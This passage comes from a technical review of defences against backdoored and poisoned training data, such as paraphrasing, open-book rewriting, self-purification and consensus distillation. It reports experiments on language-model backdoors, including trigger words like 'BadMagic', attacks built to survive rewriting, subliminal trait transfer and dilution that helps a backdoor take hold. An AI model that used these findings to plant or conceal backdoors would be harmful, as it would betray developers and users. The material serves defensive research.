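| Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data | 2,500 images | The poisoned model |
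| BeDKD | 320 texts per class | People who labelled them correctly |
| The Victim and The Beneficiary | None | The suspect dataset for credible images, the new model for the rest |

Mixing images doesn't correct false labels. A picture of a dog stamped with a trigger and labelled "cat" still contributes to "cat", only in smaller portions. Borgnia and colleagues used correct labels throughout, so their results don't show how well mixing works when labels are false.

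Pang and colleagues measured how much inferred labels matter by replacing the poisoned model's probabilities with its single most likely class. On CIFAR-10 images, where the model is usually right, clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.5% and attack success fell from 3.7% to 2.8%. On Tiny ImageNet images, many of which belong to none of the ten classes, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8% and attack success rose by about one percentage point. These wrong labels had little to do with the trigger, so they mostly reduced accuracy.

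Errors that correlate with the trigger are more dangerous. Zhu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time against the attack that uses a different trigger for each image. Filtering alone left attack success at 93.0%, adding AttentionMix lowered it to 50.0%, and relabelling the suspicious images lowered it to 28.8%. Subtracting the Victim's predictions from those new labels lowered it to 1.4%. Against a simple patch, relabelling without the subtraction raised attack success from 0.4% to 1.2%, because the Beneficiary gave some poisoned images the target label again.

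Average label accuracy would not reveal this problem. If 99% of the inferred labels on CIFAR-10 are correct, 500 are wrong. DataElixir's results on Tiny ImageNet suggested that such errors do little harm when they are spread over many classes. But if all 500 images contain the same trigger and are labeled as the target class, 1% of the dataset is poisoned again.

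## Experiments and corpus measurements with rewritten text

When a generator redraws a mislabelled photograph, the label stays wrong. With text, the defender can use a *rewriter*, a language model that rewrites training text before another model trains on it. A training example for a chatbot usually consists of an instruction and the answer the model should learn to give, and the rewriter can change both.

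Suppose an attacker plants training examples in which a request for help breaking into a house contains the nonsense word "BadMagic" and the answer gives full instructions. A model trained on them still refuses most such requests but complies when the word is present. If a rewriter paraphrases every example before training, it will probably drop "BadMagic", which adds nothing to the meaning, but keep the burglary instructions, which are the substance of the answer.

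Researchers tried rewriting training text to defend text classifiers before chatbots were common targets. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) describes translating the training text into French and back in the hope of removing unnatural phrases. *NCL* (2023) paraphrased every example several times, then chose new labels by vote to replace false ones, which paraphrasing does not correct.

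### Words that survive paraphrasing

The simplest text trigger is a single word or symbol that an attacker adds only to examples with a particular label. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, tested such triggers on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In one test, they added a date to the training film reviews of one class. When they added the date to all 25,000 test reviews, the model put 24,686 of them in that class, compared with 14,003 for a model trained without the date. All the training labels were correct, so this works like a clean-label attack.

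A later thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), covers paraphrasing as a defence in more detail. It reports that paraphrasing the training reviews cut the rate of successful manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. The share of added tokens that survived depended on their type and on the rewriter.

| Added token | Surviving with Llama 3 8B | Surviving with Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
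| Country name | 18.7 | 20.9 |
| Colour | 15.9 | 5.7 |
| Date | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Exclamation mark | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| Web-page markup | 6.7 | 3.1 |

The manipulation rate was between 17.9% and 21.5% in all ten cases, even though token survival ranged from 3% to 21%. Mateos Salles concludes that a few surviving tokens are enough to leave a model open to manipulation. But the same type of classifier mislabels 20% to 24% of these reviews even without added tokens. If the manipulation rate includes those ordinary mistakes, they could account for most of it, and paraphrasing may have worked better than the thesis suggests.

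Names are much harder to remove. With one version of Mistral 7B as the rewriter, "Einstein" survived in 69% of the paraphrased reviews from one dataset and "Tokyo" in about 80%. Rewriters tend to fit every part of the input into coherent text, which is easy to do with a name. When "Aquamarine" appeared after a hostile review, one rewriter treated it as the film's title and wrote that the movie Aquamarine was a disappointment.

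Mateos Salles then trained classifiers on paraphrased data from eight combinations in which more than 75% of the tokens remained. Adding the opposite class's token to a test review changed the prediction in 62.4% to 85.2% of cases. Grammar-correction software could not replace a rewriter, because it kept about 70% to 95% of the added names and amounts. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, which covers the same research, calls paraphrasing "a partial defense" against easy cases.

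A low survival rate can also mean that the rewriter rewrote the text poorly. Few names survived rewriting by Gemma 7B, but mainly because it often produced incomplete text.

Paraphrasing clean reviews affected accuracy much more for some classifiers than for others. When Mateos Salles trained on paraphrases and tested on original reviews, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 76.1% for DistilBERT and from 78.7% to 59.4% for DialoGPT, but rose 0.3 points for Snowflake Arctic. DialoGPT's accuracy was 78.6% when the test reviews were also paraphrased, so it had probably adapted to the rewriter's style.

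### Closed-book and open-book rewriting

A developer can also tell the rewriter to remove harmful content as it paraphrases. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In *closed-book* rewriting, the rewriter gets only its instructions and the training example, so it has to judge what is harmful from its own training. In *open-book* rewriting, it also gets a few similar examples from a collection that the developer considers benign.

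Open-book rewriting starts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a training example $x$, the software scores every benign example $b$ by cosine similarity,

$$\frac{\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(b)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(b)\rVert},$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding model, and picks the three with the highest scores. It puts the instructions, the three benign examples and $x$ into a single prompt, and the rewriter's output replaces $x$ in the training set. After repeating this for every example, the developer fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way.

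Halloran and Bhatt gave the rewriter the same prompt for every example, including the harmless ones. It says that the rewriter is a safety auditor, that an attacker has put harmful content into the text, and that the rewriter should rephrase the text safely and briefly, without refusing. They used an eight-billion-parameter model whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse, presumably because an ordinary chatbot would refuse to rephrase some of the material. The prompt calls the text a "query", and the paper doesn't make clear whether the rewriter handles a question and its answer together.

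Both methods need an outside rewriter that the developer can trust, because a model can pick up a rewriter's preferences even from faithful paraphrases. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports shifts of up to 19 percentage points. Open-book rewriting also needs the embedding model and the benign collection, for which Halloran and Bhatt used UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and answers. This trusted reference collection stays out of the training set but still influences what goes into it.

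### Results against five backdoors

Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four chatbots on 800 examples, half of them poisoned, which is a very high proportion. One attack put "BadMagic" at a random place in the request. Two others began the request with "Discussing OpenAI" or "Current year: 2024". The last two used a set of several triggers. One inserted a trigger chosen at random from the set, and the other inserted all of them. An attack counted as successful if the model did not refuse a request containing the trigger.

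The comparison includes two other kinds of closed-book rewriting: a plain request to paraphrase, and dynamic prompt rewriting, which requests text that is secure and relevant to the task. CROW changes the training procedure to make a model's internal layers behave more consistently. CleanGen checks for suspicious words while the trained model generates text. The table gives attack success in per cent, averaged over the five attacks.

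| Defence | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 68.7 | 74.6 |
| CROW | 68.8 | 66.3 | 63.2 | 76.1 | 68.6 |
| CleanGen | 59.6 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 14.7 | 49.0 |
| Dynamic prompt rewriting | 53.9 | 54.4 | 34.7 | 28.4 | 42.9 |
| Paraphrase | 50.3 | 47.0 | 37.7 | 29.1 | 41.0 |
| Closed-book safety rewriting | 45.9 | 50.8 | 35.6 | 28.5 | 40.2 |
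| Open-book rewriting | 31.2 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 16.5 | 30.7 |

On average, telling the rewriter to remove harmful content lowered attack success barely more than a plain paraphrase did. Adding benign examples lowered it by another 9.5 percentage points. The abstract's figure of 25.7% is a relative reduction compared with the three closed-book methods. Open-book rewriting had the lowest attack success rate on three of the four models, and CleanGen had a slightly lower rate on the fourth.

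An average of 30.7% is still high compared with the 1% or so that several image defences reached, though it may not all be due to the backdoor. Fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's refusals even when the data is harmless, and Halloran and Bhatt don't report how often a model trained on clean data would comply, or how often the defended models comply when the trigger is absent. They also give only averages over the five attacks, so readers can't check whether "Current year: 2024" survives rewriting more often than "BadMagic", as the experiments with single tokens would suggest.

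### Running time and accuracy on clean data

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and testing it against one of the attacks took 4.7 minutes without a defence, 6.5 minutes with open-book rewriting, 9.2 minutes with CROW and 33.7 minutes with CleanGen. CleanGen also slows down every answer the model gives afterwards, while rewriting is done only once. Rewriting the 800 examples took 1.1 minutes, so a million examples would take about a day on the same processor.

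To measure the effect on accuracy, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote LIMA, a small collection of instructions and answers with no added poison, and fine-tuned the same four models on it as a clean-data baseline. They tested the models on seven benchmarks of school science, common sense, general knowledge and instruction following. Averaging the seven published scores gives these results.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
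|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.1 | 66.8 | 60.3 | 65.4 |
| Paraphrase | 56.6 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| Dynamic prompt rewriting | 56.4 | 69.0 | 60.4 | 66.2 |
| Closed-book safety rewriting | 56.6 | 70.5 | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| Open-book rewriting | 56.9 | 67.1 | 60.3 | 66.9 |

No method lowered the average by more than about 0.3 points, and closed-book rewriting raised it by 4.9 points for Qwen 2.5 7B. The average relative change for that model was 8.1%, which the paper incorrectly describes as a gain of 8.1 points.

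Rewriting seems unlikely to have made carefully chosen data that much better. Fine-tuning on the original LIMA answers may instead have made the larger models slightly worse, and the shorter rewritten answers may have done less damage. Scores from before the fine-tuning would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include them. Most of the benchmarks also test knowledge that a model acquires in its original training, so scores would hardly change if rewriting had removed specialist facts from the fine-tuning data.

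### Harmful examples without a trigger

Halloran and Bhatt also tested an attack that has no trigger and teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned the same models on a mix of 100 harmful examples and 4,900 benign ones, so 2% of the data was harmful. They gave each model 323 harmful requests from a standard test and measured the percentage it complied with.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Paraphrase | Dynamic prompt rewriting | Closed-book | Open-book |
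|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.7 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 35.1 | 54.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.2 | 70.9 | 58.0 | 43.5 | 64.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.3 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 41.2 | 71.5 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 49.2 | 33.4 |

Paraphrasing gave the two Llama models no protection and lowered compliance by only 13 to 17 points for the Qwen models. The attack has no trigger for paraphrasing to remove, so a faithful paraphrase leaves it intact. Closed-book safety rewriting did little for three of the four models, although it uses explicit instructions to remove harmful content.

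The benign examples cut average compliance from 59.8% with closed-book rewriting to 31.1%, a much larger effect than they had against backdoors. The smaller Qwen model nearly returned to its original rate, but the Llama models, which had complied with fewer than 3% of requests before fine-tuning, still complied with 26% and 33%. Some of this may again come from fine-tuning in general, because the experiment did not include a model trained only on the 4,900 benign examples.

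### Testing the theorem

The paper also has a theorem stating that open-book rewriting is always more likely than closed-book rewriting to produce benign text. The proof imagines a hidden state $\zeta$ that is either benign ($B$) or malicious ($M$) and determines what the rewriter writes. The closed-book context $c^-$ contains the instructions and the training example $x$. The open-book context $c^+$ also contains the retrieved examples, $r$. From Bayes' theorem, Halloran and Bhatt derive

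$$\text{odds}(B\mid c^+)=\frac{p(r\mid B)}{p(r\mid M)}\times\text{odds}(B\mid c^-),$$

where the odds are the probability of the benign state divided by that of the malicious state. If the fraction is greater than 1, the retrieved examples make the benign state more likely. Suppose the closed-book odds are even and the retrieved examples are three times as likely under the benign state. The probability of the benign state then rises from 50% to 75%.

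Halloran and Bhatt assert that the fraction is greater than 1 because the examples come from a benign collection. But the equation holds only if the retrieved examples are independent of $x$ once $\zeta$ is known, and they are not, because the software chooses them for their similarity to $x$. The correct fraction is

$$\frac{p(r\mid B,x)}{p(r\mid M,x)}.$$

For a given $x$, the software always retrieves the same three examples, whether or not $x$ is malicious. The examples therefore add no information about $\zeta$, and this fraction is exactly 1. The probabilities could instead describe how the rewriter responds to its prompt. In that case, the benign examples might well push it towards safe text, but the inequality would have to be measured, whereas the proof assumes it.

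A second theorem moves from the hidden state to the text $y$ that the rewriter produces, which is $y^+$ for open-book and $y^-$ for closed-book rewriting. With $\mathcal B$ as the set of benign texts, the difference between the two methods is

$$\Pr(y^+\in\mathcal B)-\Pr(y^-\in\mathcal B)=\big[\Pr(y\in\mathcal B\mid B,x)-\Pr(y\in\mathcal B\mid M,x)\big]\big[p(B\mid c^+)-p(B\mid c^-)\big].$$

The proof shows only that the first bracket is at least zero. If it is zero, for example when the rewriter copies $x$ word for word in either state, open-book rewriting has no advantage and the strict inequality fails. The formula also assumes that the retrieved examples affect the output only through $\zeta$, but a rewriter can also copy their wording directly.

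Even a valid proof would not show how much safer the text becomes, or whether a model trained on it still has a backdoor. The evidence for open-book rewriting is experimental and fairly consistent, since the method had a lower average rate than closed-book rewriting for all four models in both tests. Halloran and Bhatt did not try random benign examples, so it isn't clear how much the similarity search contributes.

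### New answers from the poisoned model

A developer can also have the poisoned model itself write new answers instead of using an outside rewriter. Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, using models that answer questions about images. Such a model starts with an answer that is all blanks, called masks, and fills them in over several rounds. It can also work with an image partly covered by masks.

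The developer first fine-tunes the model on the suspect dataset, which gives it the backdoor. The model then answers every training question with the most influential parts of each image masked. If the masks cover the trigger, the model gives a normal answer, much as the poisoned teacher in the Darmstadt experiment did for pictures without a white square. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model on the original images, triggers included, paired with the new answers.

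To decide what to mask, the method estimates how much the model's first predictions would change if a mask replaced image part $i$:

$$s_i=\tfrac12\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F\,J_i\,\Delta e_i,\qquad F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}.$$

Here $\Delta e_i$ is the difference between the numbers that represent the image part and those for a mask, and $J_i$ describes how the model's raw scores respond to a change in that part. The matrix $F$, computed from the predicted probabilities $p$, converts a change in raw scores into a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. A trigger that controls the answer should have a very high score. In the main tests, the method masked the top 30% of image parts for the model LLaDA-V and the top 50% for LaViDa.

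Wan and colleagues used a small black square as the trigger and poisoned 20% of the examples, or 40% for one LaViDa test. The attacker wanted the model to refuse to answer, to insert a fixed marker or to describe a dog as a boat. The comparison includes a perfect filter that removes every poisoned example, which no real filter can be relied on to do. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Model and attack | No defence | Perfect filter | Self-purification |
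|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V, refusal | 98.5 | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaDA-V, marker | 92.5 | 74.5 | 0.5 |
| LLaDA-V, dog as boat | 94.5 | 78.5 | 0.5 |
| LaViDa, refusal | 93.5 | 59.5 | 1.5 |
| LaViDa, marker | 93.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LaViDa, dog as boat | 90.0 | 26.0 | 1.0 |

Attack success probably stayed at 95% after perfect filtering because the retraining continued from the poisoned model. A fresh model could not learn a backdoor from data that no longer contains it. If so, the result shows that further training on clean examples may not remove an existing backdoor, while training on triggered images with normal answers does. It doesn't show that self-purification is better than filtering the data and training a new model from scratch.

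The defense depended on the choice of what to mask, since attacks succeeded at least 88% of the time with random masking or none. On LLaDA-V, using the scores to choose what to mask kept the success rate below 3% for the marker attack at poison rates from 10% to 50%, and at or below 0.5% for three other triggers, including one blended into the whole image. None of the tests involved an attacker who knew about the masking.

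On a benchmark of college-level questions about images, the clean-data baselines scored 49.1% for LLaDA-V and 43.6% for LaViDa. After self-purification, the models poisoned with the refusal and marker attacks scored at most 0.6 points below those baselines, and the models poisoned with the dog attack scored 1.6 and 2.2 points below them. The dog attack used a different set of images, but the paper gives the same baseline for all three attacks, so the larger gap may not come from the defence.

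Self-purification needs no clean reference data or auxiliary model, but it relies on what the model learned before training on the suspect dataset. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned only the component that connects the image network to the language model. They had also replaced the dataset's original answers with ones written by LLaDA-V, so the answers produced by self-purification probably differed little in style from those they replaced. A developer would also have to choose how much to mask, and the tests that compared different amounts used known triggers.

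*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a related method for text-only models. The method first identifies the trigger, then trains the model so that its predictions with the trigger match a frozen copy's predictions without it. Unlike self-purification, this requires a small set of prompts known to be clean, though they don't need answers.

### Rewriting text for pretraining

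Some developers already rewrite web pages to get cleaner prose for pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, so any protection against poison is a side effect. Graf and colleagues simulated attackers posting comments on other people's web pages, and measured this protection in an appendix to the same paper.

They planted four kinds of poison in web documents that had passed every quality filter, using 257 to 310 documents for each kind. They split the text into paragraphs of at most 225 words and had the commercial model GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. After reassembling the documents, they used a second language model to judge whether meaning or gibberish had survived, and simple text searches to check for triggers and repeated phrases.

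| Planted poison | What the check looked for | Surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated question | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful request with a trigger, then a harmful answer | Trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than a rival | The claim | 65.3% |

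Rewriting would make the gibberish backdoor much harder to plant. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to remain after rewriting would have to get about 21,000 past the filters. If each comment has a 0.13% chance of getting through, that would take roughly 16 million attempts, compared with 190,000 without rewriting. The estimate assumes that the developer rewrites the whole corpus and that the attacker doesn't adapt the poison.

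Rewriting removes the third attack's trigger from most documents but keeps the harmful content. Most of the remaining poison is therefore harmful text without the trigger, like the 2% of harmful examples in Halloran and Bhatt's test, where paraphrasing failed to protect the Llama models. These examples all push the model towards complying with harmful requests, unlike the scattered wrong labels in the image experiments. But Halloran and Bhatt tested fine-tuning, and the effect in pretraining may well be weaker.

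False or slanted claims survive rewriting because they are ordinary sentences. The rewriter has no way to detect that an attacker wrote a comment praising Boeing over Airbus. The question-and-answer layout of these comments survived less often than the claims, and both survived in 34.3% of documents.

Graf and colleagues trained models on unrewritten claims of this kind, but not on the rewritten documents. They mixed the claims into the pretraining text at rates from 0.001% to 0.1% of all tokens, then tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to a new statement when it favoured the attacker's choice than when the names were swapped. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so for 52.5% of statements when trained without poison, 63.7% at the lowest rate, 71.2% at 0.01% and 71.5% at the highest rate.

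Cutting the poison tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, made almost no difference. Rewriting that removes only a third of the claims would probably also do little, unless the new wording is less persuasive to a model. Instruction tuning, which is later training on clean example conversations, helped more. After it, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 54.0% of cases at the highest poison rate, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model.

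Developers can also have a model write new training text from clean prompts instead of rewriting existing documents. According to *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025), this strongly resists existing poisoning attacks because the prompts rarely resemble the poison. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest checking where a passage came from. A developer could strip comments before extracting a page's text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare older and newer copies of a page to find recent additions.

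## Tests with poison built to survive regeneration

Most of the defences described so far faced attacks that researchers had published before the defence existed. A real attacker can read about the defence first. To judge security, a developer needs to know the highest success rate that any feasible attack could reach, and a test with one known attack gives only a lower limit:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathrm{ASR}(a,D)\;\ge\;\mathrm{ASR}(a_0,D).$$

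Here $D$ is the defence, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attacks available to the attacker, $a_0$ the attack in the test, and ASR the attack success rate. An *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the defence, can raise that lower limit. If it succeeds, the defence is broken. If it fails, someone may still find a better one. (Zhou and colleagues' adaptive attack on DataElixir, for example, left the poisoned training images as they were.)

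In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The attack still got past existing defences for models that predict numbers, and some defences left the model worse off than having none. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, found that most of these defences don't protect in scenarios other than the ones in their own papers. For attacks on a single picture, such as Rex's, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that averaging success over random targets hides how much the risk varies from one picture to the next.

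### Poison in the content of an image

Developers with few photographs sometimes use a diffusion model to generate more, a technique called generative data augmentation. Whoever supplies the generated images can poison them. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on six datasets in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*. They added four generated images per original and poisoned 20% of the target class, leaving all labels correct. In a dataset with ten classes of 100 originals each, that is about 100 poisoned images out of 5,000, or 2%.

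Six older attacks, applied to the generated images, had average success rates between 2% and 18%. The new attack averaged 71.7%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, so a developer who tested only the older attacks would have underestimated the risk. When the attacker planned for one type of classifier and the developer trained another, the new attack still succeeded 50% to 98% of the time. Twenty people who knew what triggers typically look like tried to pick the poisoned image out of five. They were wrong about 80% of the time, the same as guessing.

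Xiang and colleagues then ran DataElixir on three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DataElixir |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (reduced) | 98.3% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, ten classes (reduced) | 72.4% | 51.2% |
| CelebA faces (reduced) | 97.6% | 81.5% |

Zhou and colleagues had measured an average of 1.5% against eight older attacks on the full CIFAR-10. A plausible reason for the difference is that purification erases fine disturbances but keeps a picture's features, and this trigger is closer to a feature. But DataElixir repairs only the images it flags, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests its detection was weakest on the clean-label attack. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many poisoned images DataElixir flagged, so the problem may be its detection rather than its diffusion model. Purifying every image, as PureGen does, or redrawing each one from a description,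 as the Darmstadt method does, would help to settle this, but the paper includes neither.

The attack was designed to target generated images in general and then tested against DataElixir, so it wasn't strictly adaptive either. An attacker who tuned the poison to DataElixir might do even better.

In text, the equivalent is a false claim, which often survives rewriting.

### Patterns that clean images already contain

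A defence that removes foreign marks cannot remove a trigger that ordinary photographs already contain. In control experiments, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary triggers disappeared during distillation on clean images, and they designed their own attack to survive it. Their attacker controls the teacher's training and gives false labels to 3% or 5% of the training images, choosing ones that share a visual pattern and leaving the images themselves unchanged. One variant uses a small local pattern and the other a coarse pattern across the whole picture. The developer then distils a student from this teacher on clean ImageNet photographs.

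| Teacher → student | Variant | Student's clean accuracy (without attack) | Attack success in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | Local | 68.5% (70.5%) | 96.2% |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | Whole image | 70.1% (70.5%) | 96.7% |
| ResNet-18 → half-width ResNet-18 | Local | 59.4% (61.9%) | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 → half-width ResNet-18 | Whole image | 60.6% (61.9%) | 99.0% |

The student's training images activate the teacher's backdoor, as probably happened with the Hello Kitty trigger in the Darmstadt experiment, but here clean photographs are enough to activate it.

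Changing the distillation images didn't help much. With photographs from COCO, another public collection, both variants succeeded 100% of the time. With computer-rendered images, they succeeded 94.8% and 100% of the time, even though training on those images gave the student a clean accuracy of only about 15%. The attack's success rate fell to zero when the distillation set contained no images of the target class, but a developer doesn't know which class that is and would normally want the student to recognise it.

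When Lee and colleagues lowered the teacher's weight in the loss from 0.7 to 0.5, the attack's success rate fell from 94.8% to 52.5% for the local pattern but stayed at about 95% for the whole-image pattern. The other half of the loss came from correct labels, which a suspect dataset may not have.

Nobody has tested this attack against synthetic variations. The variations would probably not stop it, because a faithful variation of an ordinary photograph will often contain the same ordinary patterns. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time after heavy blurring and JPEG compression of the test images.

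The target class here is 30 to 50 times too large, so counting labels would expose it, as in DataElixir's test on Tiny ImageNet. But the victim in this experiment receives only the finished teacher and has no labels to count.

### Traits of the model that writes the text

A model that rewrites training data can pass its own traits into the text. In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025, according to Gisler and colleagues. Cloud's team told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those numbers, named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies also passed through numbers, even after the researchers had removed those with negative associations.

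Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps to explain why the subject of the data matters so little. A simplified version starts with a teacher and a student that have the same weights. Training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$, which gives it the love of owls. On any set of prompts, its outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ describes how those outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights move by

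$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta_T^\top\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The product can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The argument requires shared starting weights, and it doesn't predict how strong the preference will become. It also applies only loosely when the teacher gets its preference from an instruction, as in many of the experiments, because its weights then don't change.

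At the EACL computational-linguistics conference in March 2026, Gisler and colleagues presented an experiment testing whether a trait can also pass through a faithful paraphrase. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, as both rewriter and student. They instructed the rewriter to love a certain animal and to preserve the meaning of every sentence. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They then fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of these and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

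Some of the sentences had nothing to do with animals. Others insulted the rewriter's favourite, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table gives the rise in preference, in percentage points, compared with a student trained on paraphrases that the same model wrote without being told to love an animal.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
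| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

Training on text about dolphins wasn't enough to cause the effect. When a rewriter with no favourite paraphrased the insulting sentences, training on them moved the student's preference for dolphins from 31.8% to 34.4%, a difference that chance could explain. In another check, fewer than 0.5% of the biased rewriter's paraphrases had softened or reversed an insult.

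Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and a preference for dolphins is harmless. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transmission in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which acquired a preference for tigers from paraphrased instruction data.

In these experiments the rewriter adds the trait, so a developer could start with clean text and end up with a biased student. Poison already in the data can also survive rewriting. In tests that mainly used fully poisoned sets, Draganov and colleagues found that poisoned instruction data stayed effective after another model had paraphrased every sample.

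### How much of the data was poisoned

The biased rewriter in the paraphrase experiment wrote the student's entire fine-tuning set. That is realistic if the developer's own rewriter has the unwanted trait, because it processes every document, but much less so for an outsider who can add only some of the examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that subliminal learning nearly disappears when an unbiased teacher supplies a quarter of the data.

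Their own experiments show that dilution can also help a trait pass to the student when the trait depends on a trigger. They told a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when all the lists were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned.

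Clarke and colleagues suggest that without the ordinary lists, the student's training data doesn't show whether German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers. A test on fully poisoned data can therefore underestimate a backdoor as well as exaggerate one. In the same experiments, removing the names from the prompts reduced the German rate to 0% in all nine settings, so a rewriter that dropped the trigger might break the link, though they didn't test one.

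In the two image attacks, Xiang and colleagues poisoned about 2% of a ten-class dataset, and Lee and colleagues poisoned 3% to 5% of the teacher's data. A supplier of images or models could poison that much. Both shares are far larger than the 0.00016% of training text that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

### Distillation from several teachers

If the data comes from several sources, a developer can train one teacher on each and keep only what the teachers agree on. In *Defense via Consensus*, first released in July 2026, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues do this in three stages. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each source, have the copies jointly write new answers to all the training prompts, and train a fresh student on those answers.

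The teachers write one token at a time. Under the simplest rule, each possible token $v$ gets the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\min}(v)=\frac{\min_i \pi_i(v)}{\sum_u \min_i \pi_i(u)}.$$

Suppose training on one source makes its teacher start every answer with "Eagle", and training on another makes its teacher start with "Topaz". The first teacher gives "Eagle" a probability of 0.9, the second gives "Topaz" 0.9, and both give the ordinary opening "Try" 0.1. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each word leaves zero for "Eagle" and "Topaz" and 0.1 for "Try", which becomes 1 after rescaling. Averaging the probabilities would leave "Eagle" at 0.45.

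A stricter rule compares each teacher with the base model. It changes a token's probability only if all the teachers moved it in the same direction. The change, before rescaling, is the smallest one any teacher made. The table shows the results for students trained on the new answers, with the minimum rule in the first row and the stricter rule in the others.

| Unwanted behaviour in the sources | Shared skill retained | Unwanted behaviour in the student |
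|---|---|---|
| A fixed opening word, different for each source | 94.1% of answers ended with the joke that both sources taught | None in 320 answers |
| A hidden love of pandas or eagles | 86.2% of answers ended with the joke | 0.55 points above the base model |
| Bad medical advice, from one to three of four teachers | 86.4% to 87.5% accuracy at classifying requests (base model: 65.8%) | 2.5% to 5.0% of medical answers |

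Requiring every teacher to agree can also discard useful skills. When one of four sources didn't teach the joke, it appeared in none of 128 answers under the minimum rule, but in 104 under a rule that needed only three teachers to agree. However, the looser rule allowed more bad answers as more teachers had bad medical data. Out of 80 answers, 1 was bad with one such teacher, 13 with two and 36 with three.

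This defence needs no clean examples, but it needs a record of where each example came from. It also assumes that more sources teach the skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. An attacker can break that assumption by posing as multiple sources, for example by posting comments across thousands of websites. In the medical test, the teachers with bad data all trained on the same examples and differed only in their random seeds, so the test doesn't show how well the defence would work with independent sources. Narang and colleagues haven't tested it against sources that adapt to the agreement rule.

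### Generators unrelated to the source of the data

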